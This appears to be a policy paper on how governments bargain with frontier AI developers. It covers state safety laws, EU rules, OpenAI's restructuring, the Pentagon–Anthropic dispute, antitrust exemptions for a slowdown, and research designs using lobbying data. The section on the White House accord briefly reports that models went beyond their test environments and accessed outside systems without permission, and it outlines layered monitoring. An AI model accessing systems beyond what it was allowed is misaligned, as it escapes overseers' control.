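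OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. Moving would therefore not free a company from the law, but it would still take jobs and tax revenue out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

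Legislators weakened the bill's enforcement provisions in exchange for Anthropic's lukewarm support, but the bill was still vetoed. The veto is not clear evidence of the developers' power, because start-ups, some academics and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill.

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, mostly required developers to disclose their safety practices. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York legislators had passed the stricter RAISE Act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law before signing it in December.

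| Bill | Main duty | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | 72 hours | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53, signed 2025 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
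| RAISE Act, as signed | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Legislators gave up far more than the companies did in both states. At Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue, a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of sales. But the companies had faced no state safety law before and ended up with binding duties, and OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the final version of New York's law.

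Earlier commitments in Europe may explain some of that goodwill. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, the main developers had promised the European Union similar disclosures, so repeating them in California added little burden. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed the EU's code as complying with the state's rules.

### The fight over preemption

Developers that disliked state laws also tried to have Congress override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI and Google wanted federal relief from state rules, while Anthropic opposed the provision. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

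Anthropic's opposition probably mattered less than opposition from Republican governors and state attorneys general, who did not want to lose their powers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still needed Congress.

State laws can strengthen federal legislators' bargaining position. Suppose five states are about to pass separate rules that would each cost a company 2 units, and a single federal law would cost it 6. The company would prefer the federal law because the state rules would cost it 10 in total. If Congress banned the state rules first, the company would face no costs without the federal law and would have no reason to accept it. Henry Waxman had similar leverage in 1982, when he blocked longer drug patents until brand-name companies would accept competition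 from generics.

OpenAI later moved some way towards such a trade. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) describes the company's June 2026 blueprint, which proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The blueprint appeared in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. One explanation for OpenAI's offer is the prospect of more state laws. Another is that the state laws had by then become mild enough to copy. The blueprint would also let OpenAI help define the national standard before a less friendly Congress did.

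### Threats to leave Europe

In May 2023, while the EU was still writing its AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, accused him of attempting blackmail. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there at the end of the month. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. These changes showed how much OpenAI wanted to stay in Italy. Although the regulator relaxed some of its original demands, a single national authority had obtained changes from a company with no close competitor in chatbots.

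The final AI Act was gentler on general-purpose models than some members of the European Parliament had wanted. Opposition from France, Germany and Italy is a more likely reason than OpenAI's threat, which lasted only two days. In November 2023 the three governments proposed leaving such models mainly to codes of conduct. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that both governments hoped would rival OpenAI. The three governments did not get all they wanted, but the Act reserves its strictest duties for the most powerful models, and none of the European companies' models was clearly over the threshold at the time. Domestic competitors gave European governments an alternative to American suppliers, but also a reason to go easier on the whole industry.

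Meta later withheld a product instead of only threatening to. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Meta lost little by withholding these models, since it gave the weights away, and the EU lost little because Europeans could use competing models.

### Who signed the European code

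The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A month earlier, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code, but signatories can use it to show that they comply, while others have to prove compliance some other way.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the copyright rules. The leading Chinese developers did not sign.

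The Commission's bargaining position did not depend on every company signing the code. Meta could not stop the others from signing, and refusing to sign did not exempt it from the law. Each signature also made it harder for the remaining companies to argue that the code was unworkable.

Yet the signatures do not prove that the Commission bargained hard. Its experts had softened the code over several drafts, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already published safety frameworks resembling the one it required. Fear of closer inspection would also have been reason enough for a company to sign, whatever its rivals did, because the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking the Act.

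### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, which later set up a company under its control to raise money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the charity's control of the company. It needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, because both oversee charities and could have sued to block the change.

OpenAI's competitors sided with the regulators. Meta urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the conversion, and xAI's Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI over it. Both had a commercial interest in limiting OpenAI's funding, but they also gave officials arguments and publicity.

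OpenAI had a poor alternative to a deal. An investment of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed that the charity would stay in control. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September that executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort, which OpenAI denied. Moving would have been slow and would probably not have ended Bonta's authority over charitable assets the company had built up there.

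The attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October. The charity kept the power to appoint the company's board and received a stake of about 26 percent. A safety committee under the charity can stop the release of a model. OpenAI also promised to remain in California, and Altman said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

This is probably the clearest case of a government obtaining safety terms from an AI developer in return for something the developer needed. The regulators could withhold their consent, and the investors' deadline made delay expensive for OpenAI. Both sides compromised, since some critics had wanted the charity to keep much more of the company's value. The rivals' opposition may have helped, but the deadline and the two officials' legal powers could explain most of the outcome on their own. Few other developers will need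 this kind of consent from an attorney general.

### The Pentagon and its other suppliers

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disputed two limits that Anthropic placed on the military's use of its Claude models. The dispute shows more directly what a government can do when it has competing suppliers.

The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The company believed that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing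 law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's executives that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised these concerns. He gave them three days to agree and said that if they refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since labelling the company a supply-chain risk implied that it was dangerous, while compelling it to supply Claude implied that it was essential.

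Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, while requiring it to keep serving the department for up to six months. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached its own deal for classified work the same day.

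| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published contract terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General rule | All but two kinds of use | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
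| Technical control | None after delivery | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own safety software and cleared staff |

Although Hegseth had other vendors, Anthropic kept both limits in its terms and lost the department as a customer. The other vendors allowed the department to replace at least some of what Claude had provided.

OpenAI's replacement contract also set limits, but its wording follows existing law more closely than Anthropic's did, so it constrains the government less. OpenAI believes that later changes in law or policy would not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. In the clauses it published, however, only the directive on autonomous weapons is cited with the date of a particular version. OpenAI did keep more technical control than Anthropic had. It runs its own safety software and can update it, whereas Anthropic could not see the department's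 prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivering it.

The department thus accepted a degree of control from one company that it had described as dangerous in another. The court found, from different evidence, that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them. A more charitable reading is that the department objected less to technical safeguards than to a company writing policy for the military. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the government on broadly these lines, arguing that a supplier able to withhold or put conditions on critical technology can create a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

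OpenAI's terms improved after the deal. On 2 March it announced additional language on domestic surveillance, covering data bought from commercial sources, and said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Public anger explains this better than competition for the contract, which OpenAI had already won. The Decoder reports that users rallied behind Anthropic and that Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. OpenAI was also competing for consumers, who seem to have cared about the limits that the Pentagon disliked.

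The department still wanted Claude. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the official leading the negotiations emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, a new Anthropic model. The department apparently had good enough alternatives to carry out its threat, but they did not end the government's interest in Anthropic's models.

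### Refusing to buy and punishing a refusal

The government could buy elsewhere if it disliked Anthropic's terms, but that threat was small. Their agreement, worth $200 million over two years, came to at most $25 million a quarter, less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. The supply-chain designation was far more dangerous. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

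Most of the government's leverage therefore came from its power to damage Anthropic's other business, a power it would have had even without another supplier. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued at the appeal hearing that the government could choose not to buy a model that did not meet its needs.

Companies that had been divided over the contract largely opposed the punishment. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation and asked the department to offer all AI companies the terms OpenAI had received. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity, and four technology trade associations, including TechNet, filed another. Rivals can gain when a company loses a contract, but any company that sells to the government has reason to fear that the government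 could blacklist suppliers over a disagreement.

The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 the California district court found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, though it accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers. In a second case, a divided federal appeals court in Washington in September upheld a designation made under a different law, which left Anthropic shut out of military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

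The dispute supports the claim that a government gains from having several suppliers, because competition helps officials get the terms they prefer. But officials do not always prefer the safer terms, and in this case the government wanted fewer restrictions.

### Permission to slow down together

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to deliberately slow development, and for an antitrust exemption that would let them agree to do so. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026).

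An example with invented numbers shows why a company might want this. Suppose four developers are racing. One that pauses alone for three months loses customers worth 8 and gains 1 in safety, so it won't pause. If all four pause, each loses only 2 and gains 5 in safety. Each would then be better off by 3 but tempted to restart early. They need an agreement they can check and enforce, but competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law.

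Suppose the government wants a compulsory six-month pause. Each developer would lose 6 and gain 7 in safety, for a net gain of 1. The developers would accept this if the alternative were an unrestrained race, which gives them 0. But the exemption improves their outside option by letting them arrange their own three-month pause, which gives them 3, so they have a reason to resist the longer one. The exemption makes development safer if the government would otherwise do nothing, and less safe if it would otherwise require six months.

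Regular meetings between companies could also weaken officials' bargaining position. Companies that plan a pause together have to tell one another how long tests take and when their models will be ready. They could then agree on what to tell the government is feasible, and officials could no longer compare rivals' claims, as yardstick competition requires. An enforceable agreement could also help companies jointly refuse offers that officials make to them individually. Companies do not need an exemption to lobby jointly, because the US Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government from antitrust suits since 1961.

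The worry has precedents in the car industry. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The German companies had been meeting to discuss technical standards, which was legal in itself.

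Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson suspected AI companies of a similar motive. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted barriers against challengers, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Critics outside the administration agreed with Ferguson on this point. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

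Ferguson's argument works better against some rules than others. A pause at the frontier would shrink the leaders' advantage by giving companies behind them time to catch up. But it would protect the leaders if it also bound newcomers, or if the leaders used the time to sell existing models without having to pay for new ones. Chinese developers would presumably not take part, so a long American pause would also reduce the leaders' advantage abroad.

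OpenAI had its own reasons to want coordination, but a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone. Its 2018 charter promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that comes close to building human-level AI first. In late September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent on the same day.

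By then a private lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally coordinating a slowdown. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the suit claimed that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The accusation doesn't prove there was an agreement, but successful plaintiffs in US antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, so even a weak suit gives companies a reason to avoid discussing a pause.

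The suit also matters for the choice between an exemption and official guidance. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, surveyed antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' safety argument for banning competitive bidding. If companies abuse guidance, it is easier to withdraw than a law. But guidance only describes how the agencies intend to act and cannot stop a private plaintiff from suing.

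Congress had considered a narrower approach before Amodei's appeal. Earlier in the year, senators had sought to add a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A limited exemption could, for instance, cover sharing information about dangerous capabilities but not an agreement on release dates.

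The Defense Production Act offers a model for keeping officials involved. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, with officials present at their meetings, and gives companies that keep to such an agreement a defence against antitrust suits. If a pause required official approval and expired after a set time, the developers could not use it to replace a longer one that the government wanted. This safeguard would work only if officials were willing to refuse a weak proposal.

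### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the rest.

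The accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had gone beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without permission. These incidents gave the companies a reason to show that they could govern themselves before Congress acted. Trump opposed new safety rules but needed to respond in some way, so neither side was likely to press the other for more.

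All six companies, including Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, signed the same text despite disagreeing about much else, so it probably commits them to no more than the least willing of them would accept. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

The accord includes the outside audits that California's legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier. But it creates no legal duty and sets no penalty, and Trump called it only "morally binding". It includes a statement that codifying the measures might eventually make sense. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings between competitors have the president's approval but no exemption from antitrust law.

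An earlier order had also relied on consent. In June 2026, Trump set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Companies have reasons to cooperate anyway, because the government buys their products and controls their exports. The Anthropic dispute had also shown them how it might treat a company that refused.

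### The bills before Congress in December

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
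| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for some harms, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Schiff's proposal would let an AI regulator withhold approval, as the Food and Drug Administration can for drugs.

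The SAFE AI Act could also achieve a slowdown without an antitrust exemption, because companies that obey a government limit do not have to agree on one among themselves. Officials would decide how long a pause lasted, though they would still depend on the companies for much of the information. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time given Amodei's warning about the next six months.

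None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Many developers have wanted a single national standard since 2025, so Congress could still offer them preemption in exchange for stricter terms. Preemption would remove the pressure that state laws put on companies, and Congress could not easily restore it if the federal regulator proved weak. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, so the companies' best alternative to a deal in Congress may be his veto.

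### What chosen cases cannot show

These episodes became well known because someone fought in public, and companies that win quietly leave no episode to study. Suppose a government negotiates 20 times with united companies and 20 times with divided ones, and wins 10 of each. If 8 of the united companies' 10 wins happen before officials publish a draft, a researcher will find 10 government wins and 2 losses against united companies, but 10 wins and 10 losses against divided ones. The government will seem to do better against united companies, although unity made no difference. Other gaps in the record could create the opposite error.

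Mild terms may also divide companies, because some can accept a mild rule while none accepts a harsh one. Anthropic, for example, moved towards SB 1047 after legislators had weakened it, and endorsed SB 53, which was milder still. A list of cases could therefore show divided companies alongside successful legislation even if the division did not help it pass.

The cases are also not independent. The European code made California's law easier to accept, and California's law became the template for New York's. The same few companies appear throughout, often facing the same president. Counting each law as a separate success would exaggerate the amount of evidence.

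Companies' behavior may also differ from the written terms. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, the RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Nobody yet knows whether regulators will enforce these rules when a developer says that compliance would delay its next model.

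## Studies that would test the claims on AI

Researchers will have more cases to study as regulators start to enforce these laws, but more cases of the same kind won't settle whether competition between AI companies matters. Researchers also need comparisons, and they should say beforehand which results would count against each claim.

| Claim | Outcome to measure | Comparison | Result that would count against it |
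| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More competition lowers lobbying for shared-interest rules | Hours or money the whole industry spends on such rules, including through associations | The industry before and after it gains or loses a rival | Spending holds steady or rises when a rival enters, or falls after a merger |
| More competition raises lobbying over divisive rules | Hours or money all sides spend on such rules | The same | Spending holds steady or falls when a rival enters |
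| Divided firms give policymakers better terms | Share of a government's first demands that survive in the final text | Demands that split the companies, and equally costly ones that they all oppose | Both kinds survive equally often |
| Exit threats and rivalry between governments worsen those terms | Terms a company accepts beyond what it already does elsewhere | Governments whose markets the company could afford to leave, and those it could not | Both get equally good terms |

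A finding of no difference counts against a claim only if the study was large enough to detect one.

### Following provisions from draft to draft

A single bill contains many provisions, so it allows many comparisons between divided and united companies. Two coders would label each provision of each AI bill as shared-interest or divisive from its text alone. Other researchers would record each company's position and whether the next draft strengthened, weakened or removed the provision.

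The coders should not know the companies' positions. Otherwise they might call a provision divisive just because companies disagreed about it. They should also estimate what each provision would cost each company, because mild provisions are more likely both to divide companies and to survive.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists 13 changes that legislators made to California's SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They dropped outside audits and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. Both changes helped every large developer, so a coder would probably label those provisions shared-interest. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, which helped mid-sized developers but not their largest rivals. Three business associations, including TechNet,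 then complained that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. A coder should therefore not count the higher threshold as a concession to the whole industry.

Positions are harder to record than changes in the text. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) lists no public stance on SB 53 for OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and lists Google's opposition only through TechNet. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and registered its own support for the bill, so researchers should check its entries against other sources. For example, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) describes companies other than Anthropic as supporting federal preemption, but the institute found no public stance on it from xAI. Researchers should also code silence separately from neutrality, because a company that says nothing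 could still be opposed.

Language models could do much of the work of identifying lobbying positions on federal bills. *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used one to read positions from lobbying reports, and a second model to infer others from the links between lobbyists, their clients and legislators. This produced 279,104 positions on 42,475 bills from 2009 to 2022. In 391 cases where two human coders agreed, the language model matched them about 97 percent of the time. The second model was right about 79 percent of the time, but only after Kim and colleagues combined groups that wanted amendments with groups that were merely monitoring a bill. Combining them would hide AI companies that lobby to weaken a bill's details.

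Researchers could not use donations in place of groups' positions on bills, because Kim and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.19 between those positions and a standard measure of the groups' politics based on campaign donations.

### Lobbying before and after a market change

To test whether competition changes lobbying, researchers need an event that changes the number or strength of a company's rivals. The merger study by Cowgill and colleagues is a good model, but a merger of two leading AI developers would attract close antitrust review, so researchers would have to separate lobbying for approval of the merger from lobbying on other rules.

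The main developers have not merged, so the first test may come from a new entrant or a lost lead. Researchers could date the loss of a lead to when a rival's model first matches the leader's on a fixed set of benchmarks. They should choose this definition before looking at the lobbying reports, because AI news is so frequent that some event will precede almost any rise in spending.

Suppose one of six developers loses its lead and then increases its lobbying more than any of the other five. In a permutation test, the researcher treats each of the six in turn as the one that lost its lead, and counts how many show a change at least as large as the real one. Only the company that actually lost its lead does, so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the event had no effect, is 1/6, or about 0.17. That is the lowest possible p-value with six developers, however large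 the increase. If two of the six merge and the researcher tracks them as one, the lowest possible p-value rises to 1/5.

*Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) concludes that a study of a single event needs at least 20 comparison units to reach the usual 5 percent threshold. A study of several simultaneous events could reach it with fewer. If three of the six companies lost ground at once, there would be 20 possible groups of three, and the lowest possible p-value would be 1/20, or 5 percent, provided the researcher had predicted the direction of the change.

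An ordinary regression may produce a much lower p-value, but that p-value would be misleading. Alvarez and colleagues simulated data with one affected unit, 100 comparison units and no real effect. A standard test wrongly detected an effect 84 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. With only one affected unit, the regression fits that unit perfectly, which leaves no information about how much the unit would have varied anyway.

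Permutation tests assume that the affected company resembles the others, and *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) notes that they fail when it does not. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) also warns of poor results when the affected groups are unusually large or small. Researchers could reach 20 companies by adding chip designers, cloud providers and businesses that build on other companies' models, but these face different rules and would be weaker comparisons.

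Researchers could also compare a company's lobbying spending with its own past spending, but that works best when there are many earlier periods and the pattern is fairly stable. OpenAI and Anthropic have filed lobbying reports for only a few years, and their spending has risen so fast that almost any recent quarter would look unusual.

Comparing one company's lobbying across issues would help separate the effects of competition from those of growth. Suppose a developer spends 600 hours a quarter lobbying on rules where the industry shares an interest and 400 on rules that divide it. If the developer hires more lobbyists, both figures might double, and the share spent on divisive rules would stay at 40 percent. If a new rival appears and the figures become 500 and 700, that share rises to 58 percent. The two claims about lobbying predict such a shift, and growth alone would not explain it.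 However, a new bill that divided the industry could produce the same pattern.

### One company under several governments

Researchers could test the effect of exit threats by comparing the terms the same company accepts from different governments, such as audit duties, reporting deadlines and fines. They would also record the company's sales in each place and the substitutes available there. If the claim is right, a government should get better terms where the company has more sales to lose and where customers could easily switch to another model.

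Companies rarely publish sales by country. App downloads could approximate consumer sales, but not business contracts. Counting substitutes also takes judgement, because an open-weight Chinese model is not a usable substitute in a country whose government bans it.

Governments copy one another, so researchers should count only the requirements each government adds to those already in force elsewhere. Suppose a company earns 30 percent of its revenue in one country and 2 percent in another, and both require it to report serious incidents within 72 hours. If the larger country acted first, the company already has the necessary staff and can comply with the smaller country's rule at almost no extra cost. But if the smaller country also obtained outside audits, which the larger one had tried and failed to get, that would count against the claim that larger markets give regulators more bargaining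 power.

The US states offer a somewhat similar real case. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Illinois passed a frontier AI law requiring third-party audits from 2028, the kind of requirement that California had dropped. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar efforts elsewhere. Illinois is a smaller market than California, which seems to contradict the claim, but none of the leading developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so the state had less to fear from a threat to move. It also acted after California and New York, when companies had already accepted most of the other duties.

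### How many comparisons there really are

Provisions, states and countries far outnumber leading AI developers. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), state legislators introduced 86 AI bills aimed at the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) uses a narrower definition and counts 210 for 2025. Only a handful of bills concern frontier developers, including those in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts listed in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

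Suppose researchers find five such bills with 12 provisions each, and half of the 60 provisions divide the companies. Legislators keep 18 of the 30 divisive provisions and 12 of the 30 shared-interest ones. This would be weak evidence that division among the companies helps provisions survive, because if every provision had an even chance of surviving, independently of the rest, a gap at least this large would arise about 15 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between survival rates of 60 and 40 percent, researchers would need nearly 100 provisions of each kind.

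The provisions of one bill are not independent either. They share a sponsor, a governor and a political moment. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.3 within each bill, then for estimating how often provisions survive, the 60 are worth only about

60 / (1 + 11 × 0.3) ≈ 14

independent ones. Comparing divisive and shared-interest provisions inside the same bill removes much of this problem, because they face the same governor. It does not remove trades, such as dropping an audit to save a fine.

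States and countries also influence one another, and a company's decisions in different places are linked. If OpenAI's head office adopts one global policy on audits, its consent in 30 countries is closer to one decision than to 30. Researchers should therefore group the data by bill and by company when they calculate uncertainty, and check whether removing any one bill or company changes the result.

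### Growth, alarm, elections and new capabilities

Companies increase their lobbying budgets as they grow, while public alarm encourages legislators to demand more and companies to concede more. Elections change who writes the bills. A more capable model can raise its developer's revenue, alarm the public and take the lead from a rival in the same quarter.

Within about three months in autumn 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, developers signed the White House accord and Democrats won both houses of Congress. A study that compared lobbying in summer 2026 with lobbying the following spring could not separate the effects of these events. Comparing provisions or states at the same date would help, since all of them were exposed to the same events. But public alarm probably affects a testing rule more than a rule on electricity, so researchers should compare provisions on similar subjects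 and use opinion polls to measure alarm in each state.

Pressure from another government can also look like influence from companies. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Virginia legislators held back on AI bills partly because the White House threatened to withhold broadband funding. States expect different amounts of this funding, so researchers could check whether those with the most to lose held back the most, and account for that before attributing the result to companies.

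### Records that would fill the gaps

The most important missing figure is lobbying effort by issue. Wisconsin requires organisations that lobby the state to estimate the share of their lobbying time spent on each bill, proposed rule or topic that takes up at least 10 percent of that time. According to the Wisconsin Ethics Commission, they must also separate time spent communicating with officials from research and other preparation. A federal version would let researchers compare effort on shared-interest and divisive bills, although one bill often contains both kinds of provision.

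The 10 percent threshold would be too high for companies that lobby on many subjects. If Anthropic had split its time equally among the 25 matters under the main heading of its second-quarter report, each would have taken 4 percent, and none would have required an estimate.

Researchers also need to know which side each company took on a bill. Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024), in *CHORUS*, collected more than 13 million positions on bills in 17 states from lobbying disclosures and testimony. Some of those states require lobbyists to disclose their positions, and a similar rule for people who lobby Congress would fill a large gap in the data.

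Records of meetings are incomplete partly because a chief executive can meet many senators without spending enough time on lobbying to count as a lobbyist. The Federal Communications Commission's rule on reporting private contacts would be a better model for a new AI regulator, because it covers contacts by anyone.

Published drafts show how a bill changed but not who supplied the wording. Legislators could publish the amendments that companies send them, though this would miss suggestions made by telephone. Written comments to agencies are easier to study. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, assembled 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal consultations on AI, and had to request some under the Freedom of Information Act. They cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with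 no change to the binding text. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore exaggerate that company's influence.

Some campaign donors remain anonymous by giving through nonprofit groups. A 2022 Arizona law requires groups that spend heavily on campaigns in the state to name the original source of large donations. The proposed federal DISCLOSE Act would require groups that spend on federal elections to name donors of $10,000 or more. Neither measure would reveal what a donor had asked for.

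Private commitments to governments may be the hardest to find. Under SB 53, developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From 2027, California must also report each year on serious incidents, but only in anonymous totals that researchers will not be able to link to particular companies. Agencies could publish their agreements with developers after a delay, with trade secrets removed.

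New rules would also need enforcement. GAO reports that Congress referred 12,391 cases of missing lobbying reports to the Justice Department between 2016 and 2025. In Wisconsin, an organisation that fails to report within ten business days of a warning may not use lobbyists until it reports.

### What the Congress of 2027 could reveal

Bills that the old Congress has not passed will lapse when the new one meets in January 2027. Sponsors of the frontier AI bills will have to reintroduce them, and the new texts will show which demands they dropped or added after the election. Committee votes on amendments will show which provisions members were willing to defend in public.

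Researchers should study the provisions in draft bills rather than rely on whether a bill becomes law. Of 82,967 bills introduced in Congress since 2015, 558 had titles about AI, and only 14 of those became law, according to *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). A study of enacted laws would therefore have very few cases, while the drafts could provide hundreds of provisions.

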